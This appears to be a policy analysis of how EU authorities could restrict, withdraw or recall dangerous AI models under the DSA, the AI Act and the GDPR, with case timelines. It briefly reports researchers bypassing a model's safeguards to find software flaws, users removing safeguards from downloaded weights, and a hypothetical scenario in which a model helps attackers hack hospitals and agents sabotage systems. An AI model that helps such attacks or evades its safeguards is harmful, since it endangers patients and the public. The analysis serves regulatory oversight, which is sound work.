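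### Whether ChatGPT is covered

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI had reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, and 159.1 million by the time of designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, as the only other search engines in this tier.

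The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land gives it as the end of December. Article 36 is in the same section of the DSA as these duties, so the Commission could not yet use it to bind OpenAI in early December 2026.

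It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In its full press release, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. But in many conversations, the model answers from what it learned in training, without searching. The Commission also announces powers to investigate "any related system".

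Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, summarises a Politico report that the search engine designation leaves these conversations largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses with it whom to vote for. Stan argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have had the drawback of implying that its answers were someone else's material, because platforms have legal protection for content that their users upload. Article 36 applies to both platforms and search engines, so in a crisis the label matters only if it leaves part of the service uncovered.

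In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could still be covered, because OpenAI must assess the risks from its service "and its related systems", and chat is arguably one of these. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further and argue that OpenAI should have to assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's platform-like features as well as its search.

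This argument is weaker for the crisis mechanism than for risk assessments. The words "related systems" appear in Article 34, on risk assessment, but Article 36 refers only to how a company's "services" work and how people use them. OpenAI could accept that chat belongs in its yearly risk assessment and still deny that a crisis decision can cover it. The Commission could reply that Article 36 takes its measures from Article 35, which addresses the risks companies identify under Article 34.

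During a pandemic, Article 36 would clearly apply if ChatGPT searched the web and repeated a fake cure from a fraudulent site. It might not apply if ChatGPT, without searching, explained how to grow a pathogen, though this is more dangerous.

### Assistants built into other services

The legal position is clearer for an assistant that is part of a designated service. In October 2025, the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of another service (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). A Commission source later cited Grok, which is built into the social network X, as an example of an AI tool that needs a different analysis from ChatGPT (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

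The Commission has already applied this approach. In 2024 it demanded information from Microsoft about the risks of generative AI features in Bing, and on 26 January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. The AI summaries in Google Search should count too, because Google presents them as part of its search results. The AI Office also supervises AI in these services under the AI Act, whoever developed it.

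An assistant may still fall outside the DSA's strictest tier if the designation does not cover the part of the service it is in. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature, which broadcasts posts to followers, had 51.7 million monthly users. If Meta's AI assistant gave dangerous advice in a private WhatsApp chat, Meta could argue that Article 36 did not apply, even though it would apply to the same assistant on Facebook.

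The mechanism does not cover assistants that are neither designated themselves nor part of a designated service. Anthropic's Claude and the separate Gemini app were both in this position when the Commission designated ChatGPT. Article 36 also gives the Commission no power over a model that a developer sells through an API.

### The mechanism's origins and critics

Legislators wrote Article 36 to counter propaganda and disinformation. The Commission's 2020 proposal for the DSA contained only voluntary crisis protocols. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and platforms had to remove their content. The Commission then asked for the power to require extra measures from platforms in future crises. Negotiators took up this request in March 2022, in their third round of talks, when the law was almost finished. A European Parliament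 summary links the new article to Russia's aggression and its effect on "the manipulation of online information".

In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations signed a statement against the proposal. They objected that the Commission could "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency" and keep its measures in place for years, because the draft set no time limit. The digital rights group Access Now warned of far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression and access to information.

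The final text meets two of these objections, because the Commission now needs the Board's recommendation and the actions it requires expire after three months. The DSA Observatory still thinks that the Commission has a great deal of power, mainly because the definition of a crisis is vague. But it understates one safeguard by saying that the Commission must "aim to ensure" the three-month limit, when Article 36(3) obliges the Commission to ensure it.

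Leaving the choice of measures to companies suits a law about speech because it keeps public authorities from dictating what people may read during a war. That reason is weaker when the danger is a faulty AI feature, since the authorities may know exactly what has to stop and little lawful speech depends on the feature.

### Other tools used in past crises

The Commission has to publish any decision under Article 36, and none is known up to early December 2026.

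After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and false content spread quickly on the large platforms. The Commission could not have used the mechanism because the Board did not exist until February 2024. Instead, it sent formal requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok. On 20 October it also adopted Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425, which encouraged Member States to name their Digital Services Coordinators early and to work together in an informal network that could meet at short notice. Because the recommendation was not binding, it was a substitute for the missing Board and not a form of the crisis mechanism.

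For elections, the Commission has relied on the DSA's ordinary rules. In March 2024 it published guidelines on how platforms and search engines should reduce risks to elections, including those from AI-generated content. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after allegations of a covert campaign on TikTok. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data and opened an investigation within two weeks. The vote was already over by then, so three months of emergency measures would have added little.

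The Commission can open investigations and request information without the support of a majority of the Board and without publicly announcing a crisis. It may therefore prefer these tools even when it could use Article 36.

### Voluntary crisis protocols

Under Article 48, companies can agree in advance on what they will do in a crisis. The Board may recommend that the Commission start work on such a protocol, and the Commission then encourages companies to help draw it up, test it and apply it. Smaller platforms and search engines can also take part. The measures may include showing official information prominently, naming an emergency contact and moving more staff to content moderation. The Commission must aim to ensure that each protocol sets out when it takes effect, who does what, how long the measures last and how it protects fundamental rights.

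A protocol could settle in advance matters concerning AI assistants that are difficult to decide during a flood. The companies might agree, for instance, that their assistants will refer anyone who asks about evacuation to the national emergency service's website, and that each company will give that service a phone number that someone answers at night.

Companies do not have to join a crisis protocol, and if it works badly the Commission can only ask the participants to revise it. But yearly independent audits check whether very large services keep their promises under these protocols. The DSA Observatory adds that breaking a promise could count against a company, and lead to a fine, if the protocol was one of its measures for reducing systemic risks.

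In November 2025, as part of its European Democracy Shield plans, the Commission announced that it would prepare a DSA incidents and crisis protocol. The protocol is meant to help authorities coordinate and react quickly to large, potentially cross-border information operations. It could be useful if someone used AI to flood several countries with fake news reports, but it was not designed for emergencies such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems.

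### Interim measures and blocking

Two other parts of the DSA allow an authority to decide what happens to a service. Unlike the crisis mechanism, both require a breach of the DSA.

| | Crisis mechanism (Article 36) | Interim measures (Article 70) | Blocking (Articles 51 and 82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission, on the Board's recommendation | Commission | National court |
| Main conditions | Serious threat to public security or health | Likely breach; urgent risk of serious damage to users | Continuing breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening life or safety; other powers exhausted |
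| Who chooses the measure | The company | Commission | Court |
| Duration | Up to 3 months, plus up to 3 more | A specified period, renewable | 4 weeks, renewable |

Article 70 is a better tool than the crisis mechanism for switching off an AI feature. The Commission must first open proceedings, but it can do so the same day, and it needs only a prima facie finding of infringement. It can then order the company to suspend the specific feature. A company that disobeys faces daily penalties as well as fines of up to 6% of turnover.

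The Commission came close to issuing such an order in April 2024. TikTok had launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing whether the rewards were addictive. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw them legally binding. A social network could switch off an AI assistant as easily as TikTok suspended the rewards.

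In many cases the breach will not be hard to find. Very large services must assess the risks of a new function before they introduce it, if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and they must take effective measures to reduce them. An assistant that invents evacuation orders suggests that the network assessed or reduced the risks badly. The requirement of damage to users is harder to meet. It covers residents who follow a false order, but not a hospital that hackers attack with an assistant's help, unless the hospital also uses the service.

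The Commission could also combine Articles 36 and 70. If a company answered a crisis decision with measures that clearly did not work, the Commission could open proceedings for a breach of Article 36 and order an effective measure under Article 70. The company would have a weak case for objecting that this takes away its right to choose, because that right covers only the choice between effective measures, and the company would already have refused to apply any.

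Blocking a whole service is much harder. Under Article 82, the Commission must first have used all its own powers and failed to end the breach. It then gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment, and asks the Digital Services Coordinator in the company's EU home country to act. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The coordinator must require the company's management to adopt a plan to end the breach. It can ask a court to restrict access temporarily only if the plan fails and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

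During the French riots of summer 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, suggested that the EU could quickly ban platforms that did not remove calls for violence. Access Now and dozens of other organisations asked him to clarify, and he replied that suspending a service was a last resort.

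## Whether an order can be carried out

The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so the provider's engineers have to carry out any withdrawal, sometimes with help from the cloud companies that also sell the model. If the model runs on the provider's own computers, withdrawing it can take a few hours. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can get all the copies back.

### Models on the provider's own computers

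Customers of a hosted model send each request to the provider's servers, so the provider can limit or end the service by changing which requests the servers accept. The provider has four main ways to comply, whether the order is for restriction, withdrawal or recall.

| Measure | What the provider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block EU customers | Refuses requests from EU accounts and internet addresses | Users can disguise their location, and attackers elsewhere keep their access |
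| Switch off a version | Refuses every request to that version | Products that depend on it stop working |
| Return to an older version | Sends requests to an earlier model | The earlier model may have the same flaw, and products may behave differently |
| Remove one capability | Turns off a tool, or filters requests on a dangerous subject | Filters also stop harmless requests, and some customers can replace the tool |

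Internet access is harder to remove than it seems. A language model only produces text. When an assistant browses the web, a separate program reads that text, fetches the page it specifies and sends the contents back to the model. The provider runs this program in its own app and can turn it off there. But a customer with API access can easily write a similar program, and the provider may not notice that some of the text it receives comes from the web.

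Refusing requests also stops an agent mid-task, because the agent needs a new answer from the model at every step. It does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has copied passwords or left a program running on someone else's computer, other people have to find and repair the damage.

The provider still has the weights after any of these measures. It can restore the service later or keep using the model in-house, and someone could still steal the weights. If the Commission is worried about theft or escape, it has to ask for better security as well as an end to sales.

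### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The best evidence of how fast a provider can act comes from Anthropic, which withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). IsDown (2026), which collects companies' outage notices, gives the time of Anthropic's public notice.

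| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon's cloud service, AWS, announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify, a web hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |
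| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after it received the order. The announcement does not prove that every request had stopped by then, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reported the shutdown later the same evening. AWS issued its notice, which covered all users in all regions, about half an hour after Anthropic's, if the time in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) is also in UTC. An order to a provider can therefore reach customers who buy the model through another company, as long as the provider passes it on.

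The suspension affected Anthropic's chatbot, its API, its programming tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork, as The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports. It also affected intermediaries such as Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to several AI models. Requests for Fable 5 began to fail. Netlify marked the problem as resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), although Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks.

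The disruption was limited because customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. The two withdrawn models had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on them. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably do much more harm.

Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. An EU order would be easier to carry out because it would depend on where the provider supplies the model. Providers already know many customers' billing addresses and can estimate the location of the rest.

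Anthropic needed much longer for a more precise remedy. The US government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

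The model returned with this filter 19 days after the order. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore order a complete stop first and replace it with a narrower restriction once the provider has built and tested a filter. If a suitable filter already exists, the provider may be able to make it stricter much sooner.

The Commission would also have to specify carefully which model an order covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. If an order named only Fable 5, the provider could argue that it could still sell the same model as Mythos 5.

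### Getting around a geographic block

To block EU customers, a provider has to identify them by clues such as their internet addresses, billing details and phone numbers. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server in another country, so someone in Vienna can appear to be in Zurich. Billing details are harder to disguise, but free accounts do not need them, and an EU company can buy access through a subsidiary in London or New York.

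Some users would get around the block without trying. If an American company builds an app on the model and sells it to Europeans, the provider sees requests only from the American company. To block these users too, the provider would have to forbid its customers from serving the EU and check that they comply.

In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the software platform GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools to bypass the block.

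A block that users can evade with a VPN can still be worthwhile if the danger is to ordinary users, many of whom would not install one. It does little against criminal hackers, who have a strong reason to get around it and may not be in the EU. The Commission's powers over supply cover only the EU market, so it cannot order a provider to cut off a customer in Brazil. A filter against hacking requests would be more useful, especially because providers often run one version of a model worldwide and would probably apply the filter everywhere.

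### Models that people can download

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider has no technical control over them. That person can run the weights on a computer without an internet connection, copy them and give them to others. They can also remove the model's safeguards with some further training. Deleting the original file from the provider's website does not prevent any of this.

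Even limited distribution can be impossible to reverse. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people could still get the weights through file-sharing networks.

CCIA Europe warned in its comments on the draft Procedural Regulation that interim measures "could be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". The provider of an open-source model cannot get back copies that others have downloaded, but it can stop offering the files, ask hosting sites to delete copies, warn known users and publish a safer version. It can also tell the Commission how to recognise the model and which modified versions it knows about, which would help people defend their systems against criminals who use the model.

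A serious effort to reach users may count as a recall, even if thousands of copies of the model remain in use. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" a result, so the measure does not have to succeed. If a court applied the same definition to models, a provider that had made such an effort would have complied, and the Commission could hardly fine it for failing to retrieve copies it could not reach.

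The Commission has no power under Article 93 of the AI Act to make a hosting site such as Hugging Face delete a model. Article 93 covers requests to providers, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores the file. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the definitions of importer and distributor cover AI systems but not models. The Commission can still ask a site to delete a model, and a site that depends on its reputation may well agree.

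The Digital Services Act adds some pressure on hosting services to remove a model. Under Article 6, which the AI Act leaves unchanged, a service can lose its protection from liability if it knows that it stores illegal content and does not remove it quickly. The Commission could send the service its decision against the provider, but the service could dispute that the file itself was illegal, particularly if the provider had broken no rule and the Commission had acted only because of the danger. The service would also have trouble finding altered copies, because even a small change gives a file a different digital fingerprint.

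Cloud companies are another point of control. The largest downloadable models need powerful servers that few people own, so many users rent servers or pay a company to run the model for them. If the main cloud companies refused to run a model, large-scale misuse would be more difficult and expensive. Their refusal would not stop people from running small models on a laptop, or criminals and foreign governments from using their own servers.

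Someone who modifies a downloaded model can become the provider of the modified version, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less, so a person who publishes an unsafe version may not count as its provider.

### The duties of open-weight providers

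If an open-weight model has systemic risk, its provider loses the exemptions for free and open-source models and has the same duties as the provider of a hosted one. Publishing the weights makes some of these duties hard to carry out, because the provider can no longer see how people use the model or fix downloaded copies.

The provider therefore has to do most of its work before release. When assessing risk, a careful provider would assume that users will remove the safeguards and that the release is permanent. Recital 112 explains that early notification is especially valuable for models that a provider plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards.

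The Commission's best opportunity to act is between this notification and the release. It could start a dialogue with the provider, ask for its test results and seek a commitment to offer the model only through an API until outside experts had tested it. A provider that was still testing could reply that the research exclusion applied. But if the provider published the weights despite clear evidence of danger, it would risk a fine for poor risk assessment, and that risk might deter a company with business in the EU.

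### Businesses that depend on the model

When a provider switches off a model, programs that use it receive error messages. The effect depends on how the customer built its product. Some products switch automatically to another model. In others, the AI feature stops working, or the whole product fails if it depends on that feature.

Withdrawing an American model could affect many businesses. Anthropic alone has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Birchall's *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (2026). Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that there was no ready alternative if access to American models ended. European developers such as France's Mistral still trailed the leading American companies. Renting servers in Europe does not solve the problem. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains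 that American services can be shut down remotely even when they run on computers in France. The Council urged organisations to keep their risk assessments up to date.

Replacing a model can also create legal work. Suppose the Finnish company with the hospital triage tool loses access to its American model in 2028. It can connect the tool to another model within hours, but the new model may rank patients differently. The switch counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the tool's compliance and the company did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment. The company then needs a new assessment before it can supply the changed tool. Companies can reduce this delay by testing a second model and including it in the original assessment.

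Under the principle of proportionality, the Commission has to compare the harm from leaving the model available with the harm from stopping it, including harm to customers and the people who depend on them. A hospital may manage with paper forms for a day, but a utility that uses the model to plan repairs during a storm may have too few staff to plan them without it. The Commission raised a similar question in June, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was examining the "practical consequences" of the American order for European users (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

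The case for exempting hospitals and utilities from an order depends on whether the danger comes from people who misuse the model or from the model itself. If criminals are using it to write attack software, the provider could close public access but keep hospitals and utilities connected through vetted, closely monitored accounts. If the model gives wrong drug doses or its agents sabotage computers, hospitals may be among the places most at risk, and exempting them would defeat the order's purpose. In that case, the Commission could allow a short transition only for uses where staff check every result.

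The Commission should also consider whether a withdrawal would reduce the danger. Anthropic tested the technique from the Amazon report on older and competing models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the Commission could run the same comparison. If criminals could get equivalent help from a downloadable model, withdrawing one hosted model would greatly disrupt its customers and add little safety.

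Businesses that depend on the model have little chance to make these points themselves. Article 94 gives the right to be heard to the model's provider. A hospital could ask the EU courts to annul the order only if it concerned the hospital directly and individually, a condition that the courts interpret strictly. The Commission could instead ask the provider which critical services use the model, but the provider may not know about those that buy it through another company. National health and energy authorities could help to identify them.

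The provider can ask the EU courts to suspend an order while they consider whether to annul it. It must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm without the suspension, and the court weighs the interests on both sides. Lost income rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The order applies until the court suspends it, but the president of the General Court can grant a provisional suspension before the Commission has replied.

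### Providers outside the EU

The largest American developers have offices, customers and money in the EU, so they have reasons to obey an order. The Commission has less influence over a company that sells a model to Europeans from abroad and owns nothing in the EU.

The Commission can, however, address the authorised representative that such a company must appoint in the EU, in addition to the provider or instead of it. The provider therefore cannot avoid an order by ignoring the Commission's letters. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office, so the Commission can get some information about the model from someone in the EU.

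A model provider's EU representative is often a law firm or consultancy, and cannot switch off a model on a server in Singapore. Article 101 provides for fines on model providers but does not mention their representatives. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its duties, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The notice is a useful warning, but ending the mandate can leave the Commission without a contact in the EU just as a dispute becomes serious.

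Fines may be difficult to collect. National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine against property in their territory, such as a bank account, but courts elsewhere usually do not collect another government's penalties. The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

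The authorities may therefore get faster results from companies that connect the provider with its European customers. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA, after DeepSeek had ignored a request to comply. The two companies had to decide whether to remove the app from their stores. National authorities can also seek to block the website of a dangerous AI application and act against European companies that build a provider's model into their products.

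Cloud companies could cut off more users at once. AWS revoked access to Anthropic's models at Anthropic's request, but it could also revoke access to a model whose provider refused to cooperate. As with hosting sites, Article 93 lets the Commission order this only if the cloud company is itself the model's provider. Otherwise, the Commission would have to persuade the company, which might worry about being sued for breach of contract. Cloud companies could avoid that problem by reserving the right in their contracts to suspend any model that the Commission has told its provider to withdraw.

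## How quickly each route can be used

In an emergency, EU law allows authorities to issue most orders against a dangerous AI model or application within a day or two. No EU authority is known to have acted that fast under the AI Act. Under other laws, comparable cases have taken from two days to almost two years, depending largely on how easy the breach was to prove and how many people had to approve the decision.

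The times in the table run from when the authority has enough evidence and apply to cases too urgent for a full hearing.

| Route | Who decides | What the authority must show | Shortest lawful time to a binding order | How long the order lasts | Maximum penalty for refusal | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AI Act, Article 93) | Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Same day | No limit set | Fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
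| Interim measure against a model (Procedural Regulation, Article 5(3)) | Commission | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a likely breach | Same day | No limit set | None expressly | None |
| Order against a model developer's own application, or AI in a very large platform or search engine (AI Act, Article 75a) | AI Office | A breach, or arguably a risk alone | Same day, after notifying national authorities | No limit set | Fine of 3% or €15 million, plus daily penalties of 5% of average daily turnover | None |
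| Ban on another company's application (AI Act, Article 79) | National authority | A risk and a breach | Same day for a corrective order, day 2 for a ban | Provisional at first, then no limit | Fines under national law | None |
| Action on a serious risk (Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 19) | National authority | A serious risk, arguably without a breach | Same day | No limit set | Fines under national law | None for AI |
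| Crisis mechanism (DSA, Article 36) | Commission, on the Board's recommendation | A serious threat to public security or health | Within the 48 hours the Board has to vote | 3 months, plus up to 3 more | Fine of 6%, after formal proceedings | None |
| Interim measure against a platform or search engine (DSA, Article 70) | Commission | A likely breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users | Same day | A specified period, renewable | Fine of 6%, plus daily penalties of 5% | Threatened in 2024, no known order |

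If there is time for a hearing, the company has ten working days to comment, so an order under the AI Act cannot come before day 15.

The DSA is more flexible. Its Article 79, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives a company at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, but it does not mention interim measures or crisis decisions. The company still has a general right to be heard under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Commission can keep the hearing short. Article 79 does apply to daily penalties, so a platform that ignored an interim measure would have at least two weeks before the Commission could impose them.

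### TikTok Lite

The Commission got the rewards in TikTok Lite suspended in a week. On 17 April 2024, it demanded the app's risk assessment within 24 hours and details of TikTok's safety measures by 26 April (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok did not send the assessment, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU.

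Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had until 23 April to send the risk assessment and until 3 May to send the remaining information, and could be fined 1% of turnover if it missed these deadlines. Storyboard18's *EU opens second formal probe of TikTok under the Digital Services Act* reported that TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension of its rewards. TikTok suspended them that day.

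The Commission could move quickly because it did not have to prove that the app was addictive. TikTok could not produce the risk assessment it should have completed before the launch, and that was enough for a likely breach. The permanent solution, in the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, took much longer. TikTok's commitments became binding on 5 August 2024, 105 days after the proceedings opened (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The delay mattered little because the rewards were already suspended.

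A similar approach might work against an AI model that attackers were using, if its provider could not produce any test of the model's hacking ability. But the largest providers probably run such tests, so the Commission would have to show that the tests or the safeguards were inadequate, which is much harder to do in five days.

TikTok also had little to lose, because the app was new and available in only two EU countries. A provider that had to withdraw its main model would have far more reason to resist.

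### The X fine and the Grok investigation

The Commission took almost two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). This was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). X had misled users about which accounts it had verified, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

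None of these breaches was an emergency, so the case is a poor guide to how fast the Commission could stop a dangerous service, though it gives a better idea of how long it might take to fine a company that defies an order.

The fine did not immediately end the breaches either. The European Commission gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan on advertising and data access. The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission another month to decide. If all three took the full time allowed, X would not have an approved plan until about June 2026, two and a half years after the case began.

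The Commission acted sooner over Grok, the AI assistant built into X. Around the new year of 2026, users were using Grok to undress people in photographs. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. X restricted image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Pingen reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before it introduced the functions, which is much the same question as in the TikTok Lite case.

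This time the Commission did not announce a planned suspension. X's concessions may be part of the reason, although journalists could still get sexualised images from Grok afterwards. A partial concession makes an urgent order harder to justify. The provider of a dangerous model could gain time by adding a weak filter on the second day, because the Commission would have to test the filter before showing that it was inadequate.

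### The Broadcom interim measures

In 2019, the American chipmaker Broadcom became the first company in 18 years to receive an order for interim measures under EU competition law. The Commission suspected it of using exclusive contracts to keep rivals out of the market for chips in television boxes and modems. It opened proceedings and sent Broadcom its objections on 26 June. On 16 October, 16 weeks later, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying the disputed terms in its contracts with six customers, and gave it 30 days to comply. The order could last up to three years, but the Commission closed the case in October 2020 after Broadcom offered commitments.

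The order came 112 days after the Commission opened the case, even though it had prepared its objections in advance. Its June 2026 order on Meta's WhatsApp took about six months. In both cases, the Commission had to set out its objections in writing, give the company access to the evidence, consider the company's reply, consult national competition authorities and analyse how the market worked.

Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation does not expressly require most of these steps, so an interim measure against an AI model should take less time. But a provider is likely to challenge the first such order, so the Commission's lawyers might want a file almost as thorough as in a competition case. If the Commission prepared one, four months is a reasonable estimate of how long the order would take.

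### The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice acted against an AI service within days. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data.

On 20 March 2023, a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the day after the order. On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change, and the service returned on 28 April.

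The Garante was even faster with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to reply. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this wholly insufficient and issued an order on 30 January. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, but people who had already installed it could generally keep using it.

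The Garante could act so fast in the ChatGPT case partly because its president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for emergencies. Such an order lapses unless the full four-member board confirms it at its next meeting. The Garante also had little to investigate, since anyone could read OpenAI's privacy policy and see that ChatGPT did not check ages.

Neither company then had a main establishment in the EU, so the Garante did not have to work through another country's authority. OpenAI has since put its Irish company in charge of European users' data, which makes Ireland's authority the lead supervisor. The Garante could still take urgent measures against ChatGPT for at most three months.

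If a model helped hackers, data protection law would be a weak basis for stopping it. An authority could act under the GDPR if the model leaked patients' records, for example, but the GDPR does not generally cover what a model enables people to do.

### How often companies gave way first

TikTok, X and DeepSeek all made changes before any authority ordered them to stop, but only TikTok stopped everything the authority had objected to. Meta also let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp, for a fee, before the order against it. Broadcom and OpenAI changed their conduct only after a binding order.

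These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the list omits companies that quietly comply after a phone call. Still, the Commission can probably expect some response from a large provider within a week of a serious threat. It should be less confident that the response will be sufficient, particularly if the provider earns a lot from the model.

### An attack on hospitals, day by day

Suppose that in spring 2027, attackers disable computer systems in hospitals in Portugal, Belgium and Latvia. On a Monday (day 0), Belgian police send the Commission the attackers' exchanges with an American AI model. The model found flaws in the hospitals' software and wrote the programs the attackers used.

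The provider released the model in 2026, and it is a model with systemic risk. People can reach it through the provider's assistant and API, a programming app from an unrelated Czech company, and the AI answers in another company's very large search engine. In this scenario, there are no public holidays.

On Monday, the Commission calls the provider and formally asks for its records of the attacks and its tests of the model's hacking ability. Time limits start on the next working day, so the earliest deadline is Tuesday evening. The Commission also tells the provider that it is considering a withdrawal and asks the European Board for Digital Services to vote on using the crisis mechanism for the search engine.

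By Tuesday evening, the provider has closed the attackers' accounts, but the attackers have opened new ones. The provider admits it has no filter against their technique and will need two weeks to build one. The Commission could now adopt a decision under Article 93(1)(c) asking the provider to suspend the model in the EU until the filter works, and add an interim measure with the same content. It could lawfully have done this on Monday, but waiting a day gives the provider a chance to comment and the Commission a much stronger case file.

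On Wednesday, the provider cuts off access, which should take hours, judging by Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026. The assistant, the API and the Czech app all lose the model at the same time. The search engine does too, unless it runs its own copy. In that case, the provider would have to tell the search company to stop using the model, or the Commission would have to act against that company separately.

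The Commission should also ask the provider to suspend the dangerous capability worldwide, because attackers outside the EU would otherwise keep their access.

A real case would probably take longer than the estimates below, which are judgments based on a handful of precedents and assume that the provider does not comply voluntarily first.

| Target and route | Legal minimum | Estimate | Main cause of delay |
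|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including the API: request under Article 93 with an interim measure | Day 0 | 1 to 3 weeks | Evidence that a milder measure would fail; internal approval |
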